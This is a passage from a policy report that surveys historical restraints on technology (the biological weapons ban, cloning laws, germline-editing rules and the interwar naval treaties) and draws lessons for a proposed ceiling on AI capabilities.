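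Critics reply that the ban held mainly where governments had little use for the weapons. The treaty's three depositary governments are the best test, because each had run a large programme. Britain had given up offensive work in the 1950s, and the United States had destroyed its stocks by 1973. The Soviet Union thought the weapons were worth having and kept them. The convention therefore seems not to have changed the behaviour of any of the three when it took effect. Most other members had never had a programme to give up.

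The critics have a strong case for the early years, but they overlook what the convention may have done later. Governments that might have started a programme in the 1980s or 1990s had to consider that they would need to hide it. A secret arsenal is useless for deterrence, and any scientist working on it could defect and expose it, as Pasechnik did. The convention also gave Yeltsin a rule to cite when he ordered his own army to stop its biological weapons work. These effects are hard to measure because nobody keeps a record of the weapons programmes that governments considered and rejected.

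The ban may partly explain why biological weapons have low military value. After 1969 no American officer could build a career on them and no company sold them to the Pentagon, so nobody had much reason to argue for bringing them back. Nuclear weapons designers, by contrast, kept their laboratories through every halt in testing.

By early December 2026 the convention had been in force for 51 years and eight months, but the Soviet Union had violated it from the start. No other restraint described so far has such a wide gap between how long it stayed in force and how long it went unbroken. A treaty can survive a violation that nobody can prove, and the lack of inspections that let the Soviet Union cheat also spared the other members from having to decide how to respond. If a violation of an AI ceiling stayed hidden for 17 years, as the Soviet one did, a ceiling planned to last ten years would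 expire before the public found out.

When Western governments learned of the Soviet biological weapons programme, they did not restart their own. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter a germ attack and did not want germ weapons, so in 1990 it sent an ambassador to protest privately. In 1961, by contrast, it had resumed nuclear testing two weeks after the Soviet Union did. A government that discovered a rival training AI far above an agreed ceiling would probably find it much harder to avoid doing the same.

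## Restrictions on human cloning

No worldwide treaty prohibits human cloning and the United States has no federal law against it, yet almost thirty years after scientists cloned a sheep, there is no confirmed case of a cloned child. By contrast, the Biological Weapons Convention binds nearly every country, and the Soviet Union broke it from the first day. If the existing bans on cloning are the reason, they are among the most successful restraints on any technology. But their effect was much smaller if hardly anyone wanted a cloned child or knew how to produce one.

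### One technique with two uses

To clone an animal, a scientist replaces the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of a body cell from the animal they want to copy, then prompts the egg to start dividing. The resulting embryo has almost the same genes as that animal. A doctor who placed a human embryo of this kind in a womb would be trying to produce a cloned child. A researcher could instead grow the embryo in a dish for five or six days and then destroy it to obtain embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any tissue and would match a patient's genes. This second use is usually called research cloning or therapeutic cloning.

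Nearly everybody opposed cloning a child, but people disagreed about research cloning, largely according to whether they thought it wrong to create and destroy human embryos. Opponents also argued that research cloning would perfect the early steps needed to clone a child. Supporters replied that a law could simply forbid putting a cloned embryo in a womb.

### The American response to Dolly

In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep from an adult cell. On 4 March Clinton (1997), in *Memorandum on the Prohibition on Federal Funding for Cloning of Human Beings*, barred all federal agencies from funding human cloning. Earlier rules had restricted embryo research, but they did not cover every agency or explicitly mention embryos meant to be implanted in a womb. Clinton also asked privately funded laboratories to voluntarily refrain from human cloning,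 and gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission 90 days to review the subject.

The commission's members agreed that the technique was not yet safe to use in people, but did not settle whether cloning a child would still be wrong if it were safe. *Recommendations of the Commission*, a chapter of their report, therefore proposed a law that would lapse after three to five years, so that Congress would have to decide again with better evidence. On 9 June Clinton sent Congress a bill along these lines. A draft kept by the White House's Domestic Policy Council required the commission to report after four and a half years on whether to continue the ban. The campaign group ETC Group, then called RAFI, objected that a five-year ban was no ban at all, and predicted that it would expire just as commercial cloning began.

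Congress never passed a ban on human cloning, according to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*. The House voted in 2001 and 2003 to ban cloning both for research and to produce a child, but the Senate passed neither bill.

California acted sooner, with a 1997 law that banned cloning a child until 1 January 2003. As that date approached, a state advisory panel recommended a permanent ban on cloning a child but not on research cloning (California Healthline, *Panel Recommends Legislation Banning Reproductive Cloning But Allowing Therapeutic Cloning*). In September 2002, Governor Gray Davis signed one law that made the moratorium permanent and another that supported stem cell research (California Healthline, *Davis Signs Legislation To Bolster Embryonic Stem Cell Research, Therapeutic Cloning*).

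It was probably easy for California to make its temporary ban on human cloning permanent because nobody influential there was waiting to clone a child, and the stem cell researchers, who did have something to lose, got what they wanted in the other law. The scientists who paused their work in 1974 and 2012 were waiting to resume it, and those pauses ended.

### What American law forbids now

No federal statute prohibits human cloning, whether to produce a child or for research. But Clinton's order still restricts federal funding, and every year since 1996 Congress has passed a budget condition barring the health department from funding research that creates or destroys human embryos.

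The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also claims authority over attempts to clone a child. It first did so in January 1998, after Richard Seed, a physicist from Illinois, said on national radio that he would open a cloning clinic and had four couples ready. Seed had no medical degree, no laboratory and little money, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Warns Against Human Cloning Attempt*. That October, the agency told research ethics boards in its *Letter about Human Cloning* (1998) that anyone who wanted to clone a person must apply to it first. It has said it would refuse permission while major safety questions remain. An article in FDLI Update (2004), a magazine on food and drug law, described this as a ban in effect, but noted that the FDA had never formally set out its legal basis. A refusal based on safety would also be harder to defend if cloning became safe.

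State laws partly fill the gap. Sonfield (2002) counted five states that had banned cloning a child. Two of them, Michigan and Virginia, had also banned research cloning. More states have since passed bans, but others have no law on the subject.

### Europe and the United Nations

The only binding treaty on human cloning is the Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998), which prohibits any attempt to create a human being genetically identical to another. It took effect on 1 March 2001 and has no end date, though a member can leave on about three months' notice. The Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025) lists 24 countries that have ratified it. Britain and Germany never signed. The Netherlands signed but declared that it understood "human being" to mean someone who has been born, which would leave its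 researchers free to clone embryos.

The British government thought human cloning was already banned, because the country's fertility regulator could refuse to license it. On 15 November 2001 the High Court ruled that the law behind those licences did not cover cloned embryos. Parliament passed the *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* (2001) within three weeks. It set a maximum of ten years in prison for placing in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation, and did not prohibit research cloning. A broader law replaced the act in October 2009, and the statute book now lists it as the *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001 (repealed)* (2001). Measured by the act alone, the ban lasted less than eight years, but cloning a child has been illegal in Britain since 2001.

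The United Nations began discussing a worldwide treaty on human cloning in December 2001. Almost every government wanted to prohibit cloning a child, but Costa Rica, the United States and dozens of others insisted that the treaty prohibit research cloning too. Belgium, Britain, China and others wanted to leave that choice to each country. In November 2003 a committee of the General Assembly voted by 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone the debate for two years. The Assembly eventually adopted a non-binding declaration instead, which called on members to prohibit all human cloning incompatible with human dignity. It passed on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*. Scoop's *General Assembly Approves Declaration Banning All Forms Of Cloning* reported the British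 delegate's complaint that the Assembly had missed its chance of a treaty on cloning a child because some countries would accept only a ban that also covered research cloning. Talks on banning biological weapons had faced a similar obstacle until 1971, when the Soviet Union stopped insisting that the ban cover chemical weapons too.

### How Australia reopened research cloning

Australia banned both uses of cloning and later allowed one of them. The bans took effect on 16 January 2003, according to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Prohibition of Human Cloning for Reproduction Act 2002* (2002), the official text of the law. The law required an independent review after three years. *Regulating stem cell research and human cloning in an Australian context* (2008), a journal article, calls this a sunset clause, but the bans would have stayed in force if Parliament had ignored the review,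 whereas the ban proposed by the American commission would have expired without further action.

The review committee, led by the lawyer John Lockhart, received more than 1,000 submissions. Scientists told it that the ban was holding back their work and might drive leading researchers abroad. In December 2005 it advised Parliament to allow research cloning under licence. Progress Educational Trust's *Australia's House of Representatives approves cloning bill* cites a poll in which 80% of Australians supported such research. Members of Parliament were given a conscience vote, and the Parliament of Australia's *Prohibition of Human Cloning for Reproduction and the Regulation of Human Embryo* (2006) became law on 12 December 2006, 21 months after Australia had voted for the UN declaration against all cloning.

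Australia's ban on research cloning lasted almost four years and five months before it was deliberately lifted. Since 12 June 2007, licensed researchers have been able to create cloned embryos and grow them for up to 14 days. Placing one in a womb still carries up to 15 years in prison. A second review, in 2011, left these rules in place, according to the blog post *Human cloning* (2011).

| Restraint | In force from | Ended | Full years, to December 2026 or the end |
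|---|---|---|---|
| US federal funding ban | March 1997 | No | 29 |
| California, cloning a child | January 1998 | No (permanent since 2003) | 28 |
| Council of Europe protocol | March 2001 | No | 25 |
| Britain, cloning a child | December 2001 | No (new law in 2009) | 25 |
| Australia, cloning a child | January 2003 | No | 23 |
| Australia, research cloning | January 2003 | June 2007 | 4 |

Very little research followed. In September 2008 Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC) gave one company, Sydney IVF, three licences that allowed it to use up to 7,200 eggs. NHMRC (2016) reports that the company used 509 eggs and made 41 cloned embryos, but obtained no stem cells before the licences expired in December 2015. It blamed the quality of the eggs. Clinics had judged all of them unsuitable for fertility treatment, and the law still forbade paying women for better ones.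 The NHMRC's database shows no later licence for cloning by this method.

### False claims and real results

Several people claimed to have cloned humans or human embryos between 2002 and 2005. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religious group, announced the birth of a cloned girl, but it never let independent scientists test her DNA. In January 2004 Panayiotis Zavos, a fertility specialist, said he had placed a cloned embryo in a woman. He later said she had not become pregnant. Hwang Woo-suk, a South Korean scientist, reported in 2004 and 2005 that he had obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos. His team had used more than 2,000 eggs, but his university found that he had fabricated the results.

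Whether or not Zavos's story is true, it shows why the first breach of a cloning ban is hard to date. British and Australian law both forbid placing a cloned embryo in a woman, so a failed attempt would be a crime even though no child was born to reveal it.

In 2013 Shoukhrat Mitalipov and colleagues in Oregon finally obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos, using eggs from healthy women they had paid. In January 2018 a team in Shanghai announced the birth of two healthy monkeys cloned by the same basic method as Dolly. The team had cloned them from fetal cells, using 21 surrogate mothers. It also tried cells from adult monkeys, since copying a living person would require adult cells. Those attempts used 42 more surrogates and produced two infants, both of which soon died.

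### Why there is no cloned child

Law is probably the weakest of the usual explanations. It must have deterred ordinary fertility clinics, which depend on licences and insurance. But many places had no statute against cloning a child, and a determined doctor could travel to one of them. In 2016 a New York doctor announced the birth of a boy conceived using genetic material from three people. The doctor had gone to Mexico to use the technique, which American regulators had not approved. There is no confirmed case of anyone going abroad to clone a child.

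The Center for Public Integrity's *Lobbying old time politics block legislation on human cloning* cites a poll taken after Dolly in which 89% of Americans called cloning humans morally unacceptable. Scientists who care about their reputations and grants would have taken notice. But such disapproval can fade, as it did after the first birth by in vitro fertilisation in 1978, and similar disapproval did not prevent the birth of gene-edited children in 2018.

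The failure rate is a better explanation. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs. The Shanghai team's 63 surrogates had 28 pregnancies and four live births, and only two of the infants survived. A clinic with the same results would need about 30 women for each healthy child, and most of those who became pregnant would lose the pregnancy. Few patients would accept that, and one dead or badly deformed infant could end a doctor's career.

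Demand also seems to have been small. Most infertile couples can have a child through in vitro fertilisation, by injecting a single sperm into an egg, or with donated eggs or sperm. Cloning would mainly attract people who can use none of these methods or who want to copy a particular person, such as a child who has died. Researchers lost interest in cloning because they also found an alternative. In 2006 and 2007 Japanese scientists turned ordinary body cells into cells very like embryonic stem cells, without using eggs or embryos. Australian researchers now work with "iBlastoids", clusters of reprogrammed skin cells that resemble an early embryo. NHMRC (2025) reports that Monash University had made 27,469 of them under its licence by August 2025, compared with the 41 cloned embryos Sydney IVF made in seven years.

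Changes that affect one explanation at a time would provide better evidence. If scientists learned to clone monkeys as reliably as clinics perform in vitro fertilisation, and attempts on people soon followed, the failure rate would have been the main obstacle. If nobody tried even then in countries without a law against it, the reason would have to be revulsion or lack of demand. Those two are harder to separate, but clinics could report how many patients ask for cloning, and polls could help show whether attempts become more likely as disapproval falls. A ban that lapsed while the technique and public opinion stayed the same would test the law's effect, but California ruled out one such test by making its moratorium permanent.

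On present evidence, the failure rate of cloning and weak demand for it explain most of the absence of cloned children. The laws have rarely had to stop anyone who was both willing and competent. Nobody had shown that somatic cell nuclear transfer could produce a healthy primate until the monkeys of 2018. The bans on cloning a child have therefore been tested for less than nine years, and fairly mildly, rather than for 25 or 29. By contrast, a ceiling on AI would restrain companies that already have paying customers for each more capable system.

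## Restrictions on editing the human germline

Editing the genes of a future child, like cloning one, requires eggs, embryos and a fertility clinic, and governments and scientific bodies have condemned both. But editing is easier, and in 2018 a scientist in China announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. He broke a Chinese rule that was 15 years old and an international understanding that was less than three years old. Other restrictions have held so far, including an American one that Congress has to renew every year.

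### Editing a patient and editing an embryo

Most gene editing in medicine changes somatic cells, which play no part in reproduction. A doctor can take blood-forming cells from a patient, edit them and put them back. In December 2023 American regulators approved a treatment of this kind for sickle cell disease, the first to use CRISPR, a method that guides a cutting enzyme to a chosen stretch of DNA. In 2025 doctors cured a baby of a potentially lethal disorder with editing molecules made for that one child, according to The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026). Patients don't pass these edits on to their children, but they can still pass on the original mutation, as KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* points out.

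Germline editing changes eggs, sperm or early embryos. A child who develops from an edited embryo will carry the change in most or all of its cells and may pass it on. Many countries treat laboratory editing differently from heritable editing, in which a doctor places an edited embryo in a womb. Zou, Li and Tao (2025), in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, describe a 2020 survey of policies in 96 countries. Eleven allowed scientists to edit embryos in the laboratory, but none allowed heritable editing.

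Few couples need heritable editing to avoid passing on a disease. Most carriers of a harmful gene can produce several embryos by in vitro fertilisation, test them and use one that did not inherit it. This fails only in rare cases, such as when both parents have sickle cell disease, so every embryo will have it too. Demand could be much larger for editing that gives a child traits neither parent has, such as resistance to an infection.

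### Rules older than the technique

Governments restricted heritable editing long before anyone could do it well. The Council of Europe's Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine, the parent treaty of the protocol on cloning, opened for signature in Oviedo, Spain, in April 1997. Its Article 13 permits changes to a person's genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if the aim is not to change the genome of any descendants. The convention took effect in December 1999 and binds about 30 countries. Germany never signed it, but germline alteration has been punishable there by up to five years in prison since 1991, and in Canada by up to ten years since 2004.

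The first US rule came from the NIH committee that grew out of the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Walters, Cook-Deegan and Adashi, 2021) traces its wording to a meeting on 1 April 1985, where three members spent the lunch break drafting a statement that the committee would "not, at present, entertain" proposals to alter the germline. The members wanted to protect research on somatic treatments by separating it clearly from anything heritable. Their rule bound only researchers with NIH funding.

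The rule lasted almost 34 years, and its wording hardly changed. It lapsed in April 2019 because the NIH ended the committee's role in reviewing such research, not because anyone had decided to allow germline editing. There is no known breach, but for most of that time nobody could edit an embryo's genes precisely, so the record is little evidence of how the rule would have fared under pressure.

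### Scientists call for restraint

CRISPR removed that obstacle. Emmanuelle Charpentier, Jennifer Doudna and colleagues described it as an editing tool in 2012. By early 2015, scientists had heard that a team under Huang Junjiu at Sun Yat-sen University in China had used it on human embryos. The embryos were discards from fertility clinics and could not have developed into children. Many Western scientists still objected, while the Chinese bioethicist Qiu Renzong defended the work as basic research.

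Two groups published warnings that spring. Edward Lanphier, who chaired an industry association, and several colleagues urged scientists not to edit the human germline at all. Doudna led the other group, which asked scientists to hold off only on attempts to produce a child. Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, joined her, and *Emerging ethical perspectives* notes that they explicitly drew the parallel with Asilomar. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a moratorium the same year, according to *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection*.

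In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese academies held an international summit in Washington. Its organising committee concluded that heritable editing would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" in favour of a proposed use. The committee gave no date by which these conditions might be met and did not say who would judge whether a consensus existed. Berg's group, by contrast, had named a meeting, only months away, at which scientists would decide what to do next.

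### A ban that Congress renews each year

That same month, Congress added a condition, called a rider, to the spending bill that funds the FDA. Anyone who wants to test a new drug or biological product on people in the United States must first apply to the FDA, and can normally begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. The FDA treats an edited embryo as such a product.

The version of the rider that Congress passed for the 2026 fiscal year bars the FDA from spending money even to acknowledge an application for research in which someone creates or modifies a human embryo "to include a heritable genetic modification". The law treats any such application as never received, so the 30-day review period never starts and no trial can lawfully begin. The rider does not create a new crime or affect privately funded work that stays in the laboratory, but a clinic that went ahead without the FDA's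 permission would be breaking ordinary drug law.

Conditions in a spending law normally expire with its funding after one fiscal year, so Congress has had to renew the rider annually. It nearly failed to do so in 2019, when a House subcommittee dropped the rider in May. Biopolitical Times' *What Rider?*, published by an advocacy group that supports the restriction, said some scientists, bioethicists and patient advocates had challenged it because it also blocked a treatment for mitochondrial disease. The full committee restored it on 4 June with support from both parties. Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019) reported that Sanford Bishop, the subcommittee chairman who had removed it, came to see it as a safeguard until the committees responsible for health policy acted. More than seven years later, Congress has not replaced it with a permanent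 law.

The rider almost certainly still applies in late 2026, although the 2026 spending law ran out on 30 September. None of the twelve regular spending bills for 2027 had cleared Congress by the start of that month (Smith 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*), so Congress passed a stopgap that funds the government through 11 December 2026. The rider should carry over because agencies receive stopgap money on the terms of the regular spending laws, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Section by Section Summary Continuing Appropriations Fiscal Year 2027*, which covers an earlier version of the stopgap. The House's full-year bill, passed in June, also keeps the rider (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues 2026, *Riders on the Storm Part 1*).

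The rider must be renewed every year, which can leave gaps. During the 43-day government shutdown in the autumn of 2025, the FDA had no spending law in force. It is unclear whether the rider still bound the agency then, but nobody is known to have tried to take advantage of the gap.

Despite all this, the restriction has lasted almost eleven years. Keeping old text in a long bill requires no debate, but a politician who wants to remove it has to defend the idea of gene-edited babies in public. The ETC Group feared that a temporary cloning ban would lapse once companies wanted to clone people. The rider has not lapsed, but until recently hardly any companies wanted to edit embryos. An AI ceiling that needed a vote every year would face rich and well-organised opponents from the first renewal.

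### The He Jiankui case

He Jiankui, a scientist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. His team injected CRISPR into the women's eggs along with the sperm to disable *CCR5*, the gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. The team edited embryos for seven couples, according to BioSpace's *Alliance for Regenerative Medicine Issues Guiding Ethical Principles for Gene Editing*. On 25 November 2018, just before a second international summit opened in Hong Kong, He Jiankui announced the birth of twins, known as Lulu and Nana. A third edited child was born to another couple in 2019.

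The editing exposed the twins to risk for little benefit. According to *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy*, specialists immediately pointed out that clinics could already keep a father from passing HIV to his child, without editing genes. The results presented in Hong Kong also suggested that the team had not reproduced the natural mutation known to protect people from HIV, and that the girls' cells might not all carry the same changes.

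China's health ministry had barred clinics from altering the genes of embryos for reproduction since 2003, but the rule carried no criminal penalty. Hospitals relied on their own ethics committees to apply such rules, and Chinese investigators concluded that the ethics approval for this experiment was forged.

Some critics thought the scientific bodies had also made a breach more likely. In 2017 the American academies published a report that accepted heritable editing in principle for some serious diseases, under strict oversight. Zou and colleagues stress that the academies neither recommended immediate use nor called for a moratorium. Others took the report as a signal to proceed, and *Ethics assessment in research proposals adopting CRISPR technology* describes it as a conditional "go ahead". According to *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, the German Ethics Council noticed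 a wider change in expert opinion. Experts had earlier ruled out heritable editing while its risks were unknown, but now tended to accept it if the risks were first measured accurately.

It is hard to know how much any of this influenced He Jiankui. His experiment plainly failed the academies' 2017 conditions, one of which was that the family had no reasonable alternative. But the academies had no power to decide whether a particular experiment met those conditions, so in practice an ambitious scientist could decide for himself. A ceiling on AI would have the same weakness if companies could exceed it once they judged their systems safe.

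A journalist, not a regulator, discovered the experiment by finding the trial in a public Chinese registry, and He Jiankui released videos about the twins the same day. Several scientists abroad had known of his plans and some had advised him against them, but none had made them public. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, the nearest offence in Chinese law at the time. China later changed its civil and criminal codes, and since March 2021 placing an edited embryo in a womb has carried a sentence of up to seven years.

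| Restraint | In force from | Position in early December 2026 | First known breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH committee's refusal | 1985 | Ended in 2019 | None |
| Oviedo Convention, Article 13 | December 1999 | In force, 27 years | None confirmed |
| Chinese health ministry rule | 2003 | Backed by criminal law since 2021 | 2018, after about 15 years |
| First summit's statement | December 2015 | Reaffirmed in 2018 and 2023 | 2018, after less than 3 years |
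| US budget rider | December 2015 | In force under a stopgap, almost 11 years | None |

The 15-year figure for the Chinese rule is misleading, because nobody had a practical way to break the rule for the first ten years. Scientists first used CRISPR in human cells in early 2013, and the twins were born less than six years later. Counting from 2013 would also shorten the Oviedo Convention's record to about 14 years.

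The breach took one small team, the equipment of an ordinary fertility clinic and materials that any biology laboratory can buy. Thousands of laboratories could do the same work, and the restraint fails if any one of them ignores it. Far fewer organisations could train an AI system beyond human level, and they would need enormous data centres that are hard to hide. This would make a ceiling on AI easier to enforce, but the advantage would shrink as better algorithms reduced the computation needed.

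### The argument over a moratorium

The organisers of the Hong Kong summit condemned the experiment but said it was time to define a responsible path toward clinical trials. Other scientists thought this was the wrong response. In March 2019 Eric Lander, Feng Zhang, Charpentier and others, including Berg, called in *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable editing, but not on laboratory research. They wanted governments to voluntarily pledge not to approve any clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could allow a particular use if it first gave public notice, assessed the case openly and found broad agreement among its own people.

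Doudna and Baltimore did not sign. Doudna preferred strict regulation because she thought a moratorium suggested an indefinite halt with no path to responsible use. Baltimore, who had chaired both summits, thought the word implied rigid rules that would be hard to revise as the science changed. The first objection does not fit the proposal well, because the proposal included a time limit and a procedure for going further. The second is stronger, because governments may not lift a temporary ban on schedule. California, for example, made its temporary ban on cloning a child permanent.

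A more practical difficulty was that nobody could enforce a voluntary promise. In 2019 the World Health Organization accepted its advisory committee's view that clinical use was "irresponsible at this time", according to Inside Precision Medicine's *Alliance for Regenerative Medicine Joins Consensus Against Germline Gene Editing*. Around then the Russian scientist Denis Rebrikov proposed editing embryos to prevent inherited deafness. He has not done so, because the Russian authorities never gave him permission. A national regulator was enough to stop him because he had stated his plans openly and asked for permission first.

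Expert bodies then spent several years working out the conditions for going further. In 2020 a commission of the American academies and Britain's Royal Society concluded that nobody should attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists could reliably make precise changes without unwanted ones. It recommended limiting the first uses to serious single-gene diseases, in couples with little or no other chance of a healthy child genetically related to both of them. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from "prohibited" to "currently not permitted", and the World Health Organization's committee published a framework for governing the technology. In March 2023 the organisers of a third summit, in London, still called heritable editing unacceptable for the time being.

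Governments never adopted the five-year moratorium that Lander's group proposed. If it had begun in March 2019, it would have ended in March 2024 with neither condition of the 2015 summit met. The looser mixture of national laws and expert disapproval has lasted longer than five years, apparently without another birth of a gene-edited child. But the experts' wording has become more permissive, which weakens a halt that depends on their disapproval.

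### Britain's exception for mitochondrial donation

British law has allowed one heritable genetic change, called mitochondrial donation. Mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, contain a small amount of their own DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. Mutations in this DNA can cause severe disease. In mitochondrial donation, a doctor moves the nuclear DNA from the mother's egg, before or after fertilisation, into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. The child has the parents' nuclear genes and the donor's mitochondrial genes, and a daughter can pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children.

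The House of Commons approved mitochondrial donation in February 2015 by 382 votes to 128, and the regulations took effect that October. A regulator licenses the clinic and must approve treatment for each patient. By July 2025 doctors had reported eight births. More than eleven years after the vote, editing nuclear DNA for reproduction is still illegal, so the exception has not led to a general permission. Parliament defined the exception by a physical procedure, which is easier to police than a judgement about whether the risks are acceptable.

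American families have no such option. Walters and colleagues explain that Congress aimed the rider at edited embryos, but its wording covers any heritable change and so blocks mitochondrial donation. In 2017 the FDA cited the rider to the New York doctor who had gone to Mexico to use this method. The scientists, bioethicists and patient advocates who challenged the rider in 2019 were mainly interested in this procedure. A similar exception in American law would probably weaken opposition to the rider, much as allowing research cloning in Australia left the country's ban on cloning a child undisputed.

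The law is less clear in Europe. In 2019 a Greek clinic reported a birth by the same method, which it had used to treat infertility. Greece is bound by the Oviedo Convention, and lawyers could argue about whether replacing mitochondria counts as modifying a descendant's genome.

### Companies and a call for ten years

Pressure on the restrictions has grown since 2024. That May, South Africa's health department published research guidelines that set conditions for heritable editing. Zou and colleagues call their tone more encouraging than that of other countries. Critics accused the department of moving toward allowing edited children. The dispute also concerns an older statute, which forbids manipulating the genetic material of embryos "for the purpose of the reproductive cloning of a human being". If the cloning clause limits the whole prohibition, the statute does not cover editing. If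 it limits only part of the prohibition, heritable editing is a crime in South Africa whatever the guidelines allow. No one is known to have carried out heritable editing there.

On 27 May 2025 the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and its American counterpart called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable editing, twice as long as the one Lander's group had suggested. The Alliance's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) describes such editing as far too risky and ethically fraught for clinical use. The three organizations also argued that few patients would need it, since other therapies were advancing quickly. Their members have a commercial reason for caution too, because a scandal over edited children could turn the public against somatic treatments. The NIH committee had a similar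 worry in 1985.

Entrepreneurs were already pursuing embryo editing. The American company Preventive raised about $30 million in 2025 to study whether it can be made safe. According to Stein's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026), Cathy Tie founded Origin Genomics in New York, which hopes to show that the benefits of repairing disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks. In November 2025, ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* restated the call for a moratorium in response to such commercial efforts. Smith and Hunt argued for a moratorium again in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (August 2026).

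The technique is improving but still does not meet the 2020 commission's safety standard for use in a pregnancy. In June 2026 scientists reported using base editing, a newer method that can change single letters of DNA, on human embryos. It corrected some mutations and created others, according to the headline of a Chemical & Engineering News story listed by ISCT. If later versions stop creating new mutations, the safety argument will weaken and the restrictions will depend more on law and ethical objections. Companies with investors to repay will then have a product they could sell, which was never true of cloning. By early December 2026 nobody had confirmed the birth of another edited child after the three in China, and no country was known to have passed a law permitting such births.

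## Treaties that set numerical limits: the naval treaties and the ABM Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 set numerical limits, as a human-level ceiling on AI would. Each let its members have certain weapons up to a stated number or size, but they could still compete in anything the treaty did not limit.

### What the Washington treaty limited

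After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning huge battleships. They wanted to avoid a costly arms race, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022). On 6 February 1922, they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. It limited the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships, mainly battleships, and set a separate limit for its aircraft carriers (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

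| Total tons allowed | United States | Britain | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

The treaty also limited each new capital ship to 35,000 tons and guns of up to 16 inches. With a few exceptions, members could not start building one for ten years from November 1921. They had to sink surplus ships, break them up or turn them into targets. Britain kept the *Hood*, which at 41,200 tons was well over the limit. Governments negotiating an AI ceiling would similarly have to decide whether to allow any system that already exceeded it.

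Japan's admirals had wanted 70% of the American tonnage and got 60%. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new bases or fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which made it harder for either fleet to fight near Japan.

The treaty had no inspectors. Each government reported the dimensions and "standard displacement" of its new ships, meaning their weight when ready for sea but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. Naval architects therefore tried to get more fighting power out of each ton that counted. Britain put all the main guns of its two new battleships, *Nelson* and *Rodney*, ahead of the bridge, so that a shorter and lighter stretch of armour could protect them. A limit on training compute would similarly reward better algorithms.

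### Cruisers, carriers and torpedo boats

Warships other than capital ships and carriers could weigh up to 10,000 tons and carry 8-inch guns, and a navy could have any number of them. All five navies were soon building cruisers up to those limits, and by the end of 1930 they had started more than 40 with 8-inch guns.

The United States, Britain and Japan tried and failed to close this gap at Geneva in 1927. They closed it in London in 1930 by limiting their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The London treaty also extended the halt on new battleships to the end of 1936, with exceptions for France and Italy (NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

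Designers then looked for gaps in the new rules. The London treaty restricted cruisers with 8-inch guns more tightly than those with guns of 6.1 inches or less, so Japan built the *Mogami* class with fifteen 6.1-inch guns. It designed the ships to take larger guns later, and fitted them once the treaties had expired. Japan had also designed a small carrier, the *Ryujo*, to weigh less than 10,000 tons, because the Washington treaty did not count carriers below that weight. The London treaty did count them, but it exempted most warships of up to 600 tons. Japan put so many weapons on torpedo boats of about that size that one, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in 1934, killing about 100 men.

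The carrier rules had larger consequences. They allowed far more carrier tonnage than any navy had in 1922, and let each navy convert two hulls it would otherwise have had to scrap. Japan's conversions, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. The negotiators had put their strictest limits on battleships, which turned out to matter less in the next war than carriers.

The treaty was still useful despite these gaps, because the three largest navies spent far less on battleships than they had planned and the alternatives took years to develop. But a limit on one measure of AI, such as the size of training runs, would probably shift money and talent to whatever it did not cover.

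### Ships heavier than their governments admitted

Finke notes that several members violated the naval treaty, some only in spirit. One early dispute concerned the American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, which entered service in late 1927 at about 36,000 tons, above the 33,000-ton limit for converted ships. The American navy justified the excess with a clause that let members add up to 3,000 tons of protection against air and submarine attack when they rebuilt existing ships. It is doubtful that this clause covered ships still being converted.

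Japan's heavy cruisers were a clearer breach. The first of the *Myoko* class entered service in November 1928, five years and three months after the treaty took effect. It was officially 10,000 tons but really closer to 11,000. Japan did not report the excess, though some of it probably came from poor weight control during construction. Italy's *Zara* class exceeded the limit by more than 1,000 tons. The British found this out in 1936, when one of the ships went into dry dock at Gibraltar after being damaged by an explosion.

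None of these breaches ended the treaty. A cruiser 10% over the limit is only slightly better than one at the limit, and rivals could tolerate the difference. An AI ceiling might also survive small breaches if governments set it some way below the level they consider dangerous.

### Japan's exit

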